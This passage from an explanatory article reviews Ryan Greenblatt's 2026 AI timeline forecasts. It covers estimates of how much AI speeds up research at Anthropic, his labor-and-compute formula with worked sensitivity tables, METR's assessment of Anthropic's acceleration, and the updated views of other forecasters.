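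Shortly before Greenblatt's post, the AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also been impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

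In FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), every tracked forecaster who updated between January and April shortened their timelines. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because they were mostly looking at the same few models and the same METR chart.

In his first response to the AI Futures Project's update, Greenblatt gave a median of about early 2031 for full automation. A reader asked why the median had moved two years earlier. The reader calculated that if the 80% horizon doubled every 125 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon in February 2029, only about six months sooner than in the August forecast. That date looks a bit late. METR put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at slightly over an hour, and reaching a 167-hour working month from there takes a little over seven doublings, which would end in summer 2028. Even the summer 2028 date explains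 only about half of the two-year shift.

Greenblatt later said the early 2031 figure wasn't quite accurate and that, on reflection, his timelines were slightly longer. He attributed the rest of the change to faster progress, an earlier start to superexponential growth, and more acceleration of AI research by AIs.

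## How much AI speeds up AI research, and what that implies for his forecast

By spring 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's task suite could measure, and Greenblatt was arguing that the speed-up inside AI companies was among the most relevant things to track. Converting a measured speed-up into a forecast about AI research takes fewer uncertain steps than converting a time horizon, because the speed-up already includes the effects of messy tasks, poor judgement and time lost to checking an AI's work. In late 2025 he had used speed-ups to test Anthropic's forecast.

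### What Anthropic's forecast would have required

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt inferred that it could fully or almost fully automate AI R&D and do most remote white-collar jobs. He gave it about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

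To see what would happen if Anthropic was right, Greenblatt compressed the AI 2027 scenario's timeline to 60% of its length. In this schedule, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times as fast in June and about 5 times as fast in September. It takes over research engineering completely in December and AI R&D in February 2027.

Greenblatt himself expected AI to make research engineering around 2 times faster by early 2027. His main reason was METR's trend, which pointed to a 50% horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. He was more sympathetic to a less formal argument that AIs could barely do agentic software engineering a year and a half earlier and were now decent at it, so another year and a half might be enough to automate it.

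He guessed that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.75 times in April 2026, almost exactly what the schedule required for March. By this measure, AI was roughly on track for a forecast he had thought very unlikely. This doesn't count strongly against his earlier view, because the early checkpoints were the easy ones to meet. The schedule then required the speed-up to nearly triple in six months.

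### What "four times more productive" could mean

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about 4x from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using internally but had not released to the public. The figure came from a staff survey and appeared in the model's system card, the technical report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it fit the company's own experience.

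Greenblatt's Redwood Research reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is mostly about what the 4x figure means. One straightforward reading is serial labor acceleration, which is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. On this reading, 4x means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking.

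Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which the company would instead have to multiply its staff, with new people as skilled and well informed as the current ones. The same factor helps much less here, because four people usually can't think through a problem four times as fast as one.

Survey answers might also reflect how much longer people's current tasks would take without AI. This can exaggerate the gain, because people use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. If someone has an AI draw twenty charts and would have drawn only two by hand, the other eighteen may add very little.

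The share of work done by AI is even harder to interpret. Suppose AI does 36 of the 40 hours of work in an engineer's week. If the engineer needs 12 hours to brief the AI and check its output, plus 4 hours for the rest, the week's work takes 16 hours. The gain is 2.5x, although "AI does 90% of the work" might suggest 10x. Counting lines of code can also overstate the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports 8 times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

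Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial labor acceleration was about 1.55x. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would also say something closer to 1.5x than 4x.

If Greenblatt came to believe that the speedup was truly 4x, he would shorten his median for Automated Coder from 4 years away to perhaps 1.3, and his median for AI R&D parity from 5 years to perhaps 2.5. Counting from April 2026, that would move Automated Coder from spring 2030 to summer 2027, and parity from spring 2031 to autumn 2028.

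Almost all of this change would come from learning that current models were closer to the milestones than he had realized, and little of it from faster progress.

He was unhappy that such a radical claim had so little public evidence. Anthropic hadn't published the survey question or said how long people spent on it, and outsiders couldn't test the model. He wanted precise estimates from named leaders at the company, and ideally interviews by a third party. He cared more about hearing from employees who understood the different definitions than about a random sample.

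METR (2026) made similar complaints about an earlier Anthropic survey, on Claude Opus 4.6. It criticized the sample size and framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Making everyone at a company work four times as fast wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast. Greenblatt converts one into the other in two steps:

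$$R = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}R + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here $L$ is serial labor acceleration, $C$ is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases, $R$ is the speed of research, and $P$ is the speed of AI progress overall. A value of 1 means no change. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labor and experiment compute doubles the speed of research. Doubling labor alone multiplies it by only about 1.46, because the faster staff have no more computing power for experiments than before.

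The second equation reflects his view that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. Faster researchers speed up only the algorithmic part.

With 4x labor and unchanged compute, $R$ is $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.14. Overall progress is then about 1.76 times as fast, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. With his own guess of 1.55x labor, overall progress is 1.18 times as fast.

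Progress at twice the normal speed requires $R = 2.5$, so labor has to be $2.5^{1/0.55}$, or about 5.3, times as fast. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the speed of progress as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The Mythos system card put the productivity gain needed for this at about 40x, roughly ten times what the company was observing. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that figure, at least if Anthropic meant anything like serial labor acceleration. He understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x.

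The exponents are the weak point. Greenblatt considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, with compute taking the remainder, and the results differ a lot:

| Exponent on labor | Progress at 1.55x labor | Progress at 4x labor | Labor needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.18x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.24x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

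So a real 4x gain could speed up progress by anything from a modest amount to more than Anthropic's threshold. But even the lowest exponent doesn't make the 40x figure plausible, because 40x labor would still speed up progress about 2.4 times.

The formula could also have the wrong form. If labor and compute are poor substitutes, extra labor stops speeding up progress once good experiments use all the compute. Greenblatt thought his version was about right for increases of less than 30x.

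### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, outsiders got something closer to the third-party study he had asked for. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They did about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures for headcount, AI use, training compute and benchmark results.

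METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3x or 3x. The estimate covers only capabilities on well-specified tasks. This is a significant restriction because Greenblatt thought progress in taste and judgement was much slower.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

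When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure would be misleading.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

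Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its overall conclusions. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

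The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors.) He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. This supports Greenblatt's complaint that benchmarks on released models leave the public to guess what the companies have.

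### What the result implies under his own formula

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. Putting $P = 1.7$ into Greenblatt's formula gives $R = 2.05$ and a serial labor acceleration of about 3.7x, a figure Greenblatt has not given himself. With the alternative exponents, the acceleration would be between 2.8x and 11x.

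Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15x to 1.3x, which corresponds to roughly 1.4x to 2x labor.

His April guess may still have been right at the time. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May, close to the 1.18x implied by Greenblatt's guess. If both figures are correct, serial labor acceleration rose from about 1.6x to 3.7x in six months, and he misjudged how quickly the speed-up would grow.

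A labor acceleration of 3.7x is also close to the 4x that he said would radically shorten his timelines. Counting his conditional medians from November 2026 puts Automated Coder in early 2028 and parity in spring 2029, each about two years earlier than in his spring forecast. This calculation is crude, and he might not accept it, partly because his estimates were for a 4x speed-up in April, when it would have been more surprising.

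The 3.7x may be too low, because the formula ignores diminishing returns. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which Greenblatt helped to model, starts with a similar calculation and finds that doubling the pace of progress takes 4x to 9x the labor. But faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so staff need an ever larger boost to keep the new pace. Cotra thought the boost needed after several months might be about 10x. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12x. The two figures are close, but both are rough, and the second is the sort of self-report that METR and Greenblatt had criticized.

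More computing power for experiments would push the estimate the other way. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute to match. Using Greenblatt's formula, he finds that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In that formula, doubling progress takes a 5.3x increase in labor alone, but only 2.5x if experiment compute rises by the same factor. METR examined data on compute before settling on 80%, but so much is redacted that it's hard for outsiders to tell who is right.

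Greenblatt doesn't appear to have published new dated probabilities since April 2026. When he joined METR in September, he said he couldn't rule out extremely superhuman AI within 6 to 12 months after recursive self-improvement starts. He didn't give a date for that start in the statement.

### Where other forecasters stood in autumn 2026

The AI Futures Project made the largest public change. All the forecasters in its November update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A SAR exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In his version of their model, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November was less than 4%.

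They estimated when a SAR would arrive using several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste, assuming no further speedup from automation, gives July or September 2027. Extending the labor gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7x, has a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match the 1.2x in May. The methods share most of their evidence, so an error in METR's assessment or in Anthropic's own data would affect several of them.

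A SAR would not necessarily meet Greenblatt's standard for full automation of AI R&D, because AIs could outperform the best human researchers and still get more than a 5% boost from working with humans.

Cotra mainly emphasized compounding. She argued that if the feedback loop continues, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) was more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, updating strongly towards early automation of AI R&D but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after it. He argued that a doubling of progress from extra labor rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but that compute could still become one later. In Greenblatt's terms, the exponent on labor might fall as labor grows.

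Mowshowitz had been less surprised by the METR result than most. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also noted that Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted the feedback loop for years, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

The forecaster Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI that beats any human expert before 2029. This seems close to Greenblatt's view, though sceptical compared with the AI Futures Project's. In April, Greenblatt gave only a 26% chance of full automation of AI R&D by the same date, which is probably an easier milestone.

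Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, expected AI to make engineering much faster without leading to general superintelligence. METR's result is compatible with his view because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Greenblatt's trials from the spring are also compatible with it, although Greenblatt expected faster engineering to speed up research a good deal.
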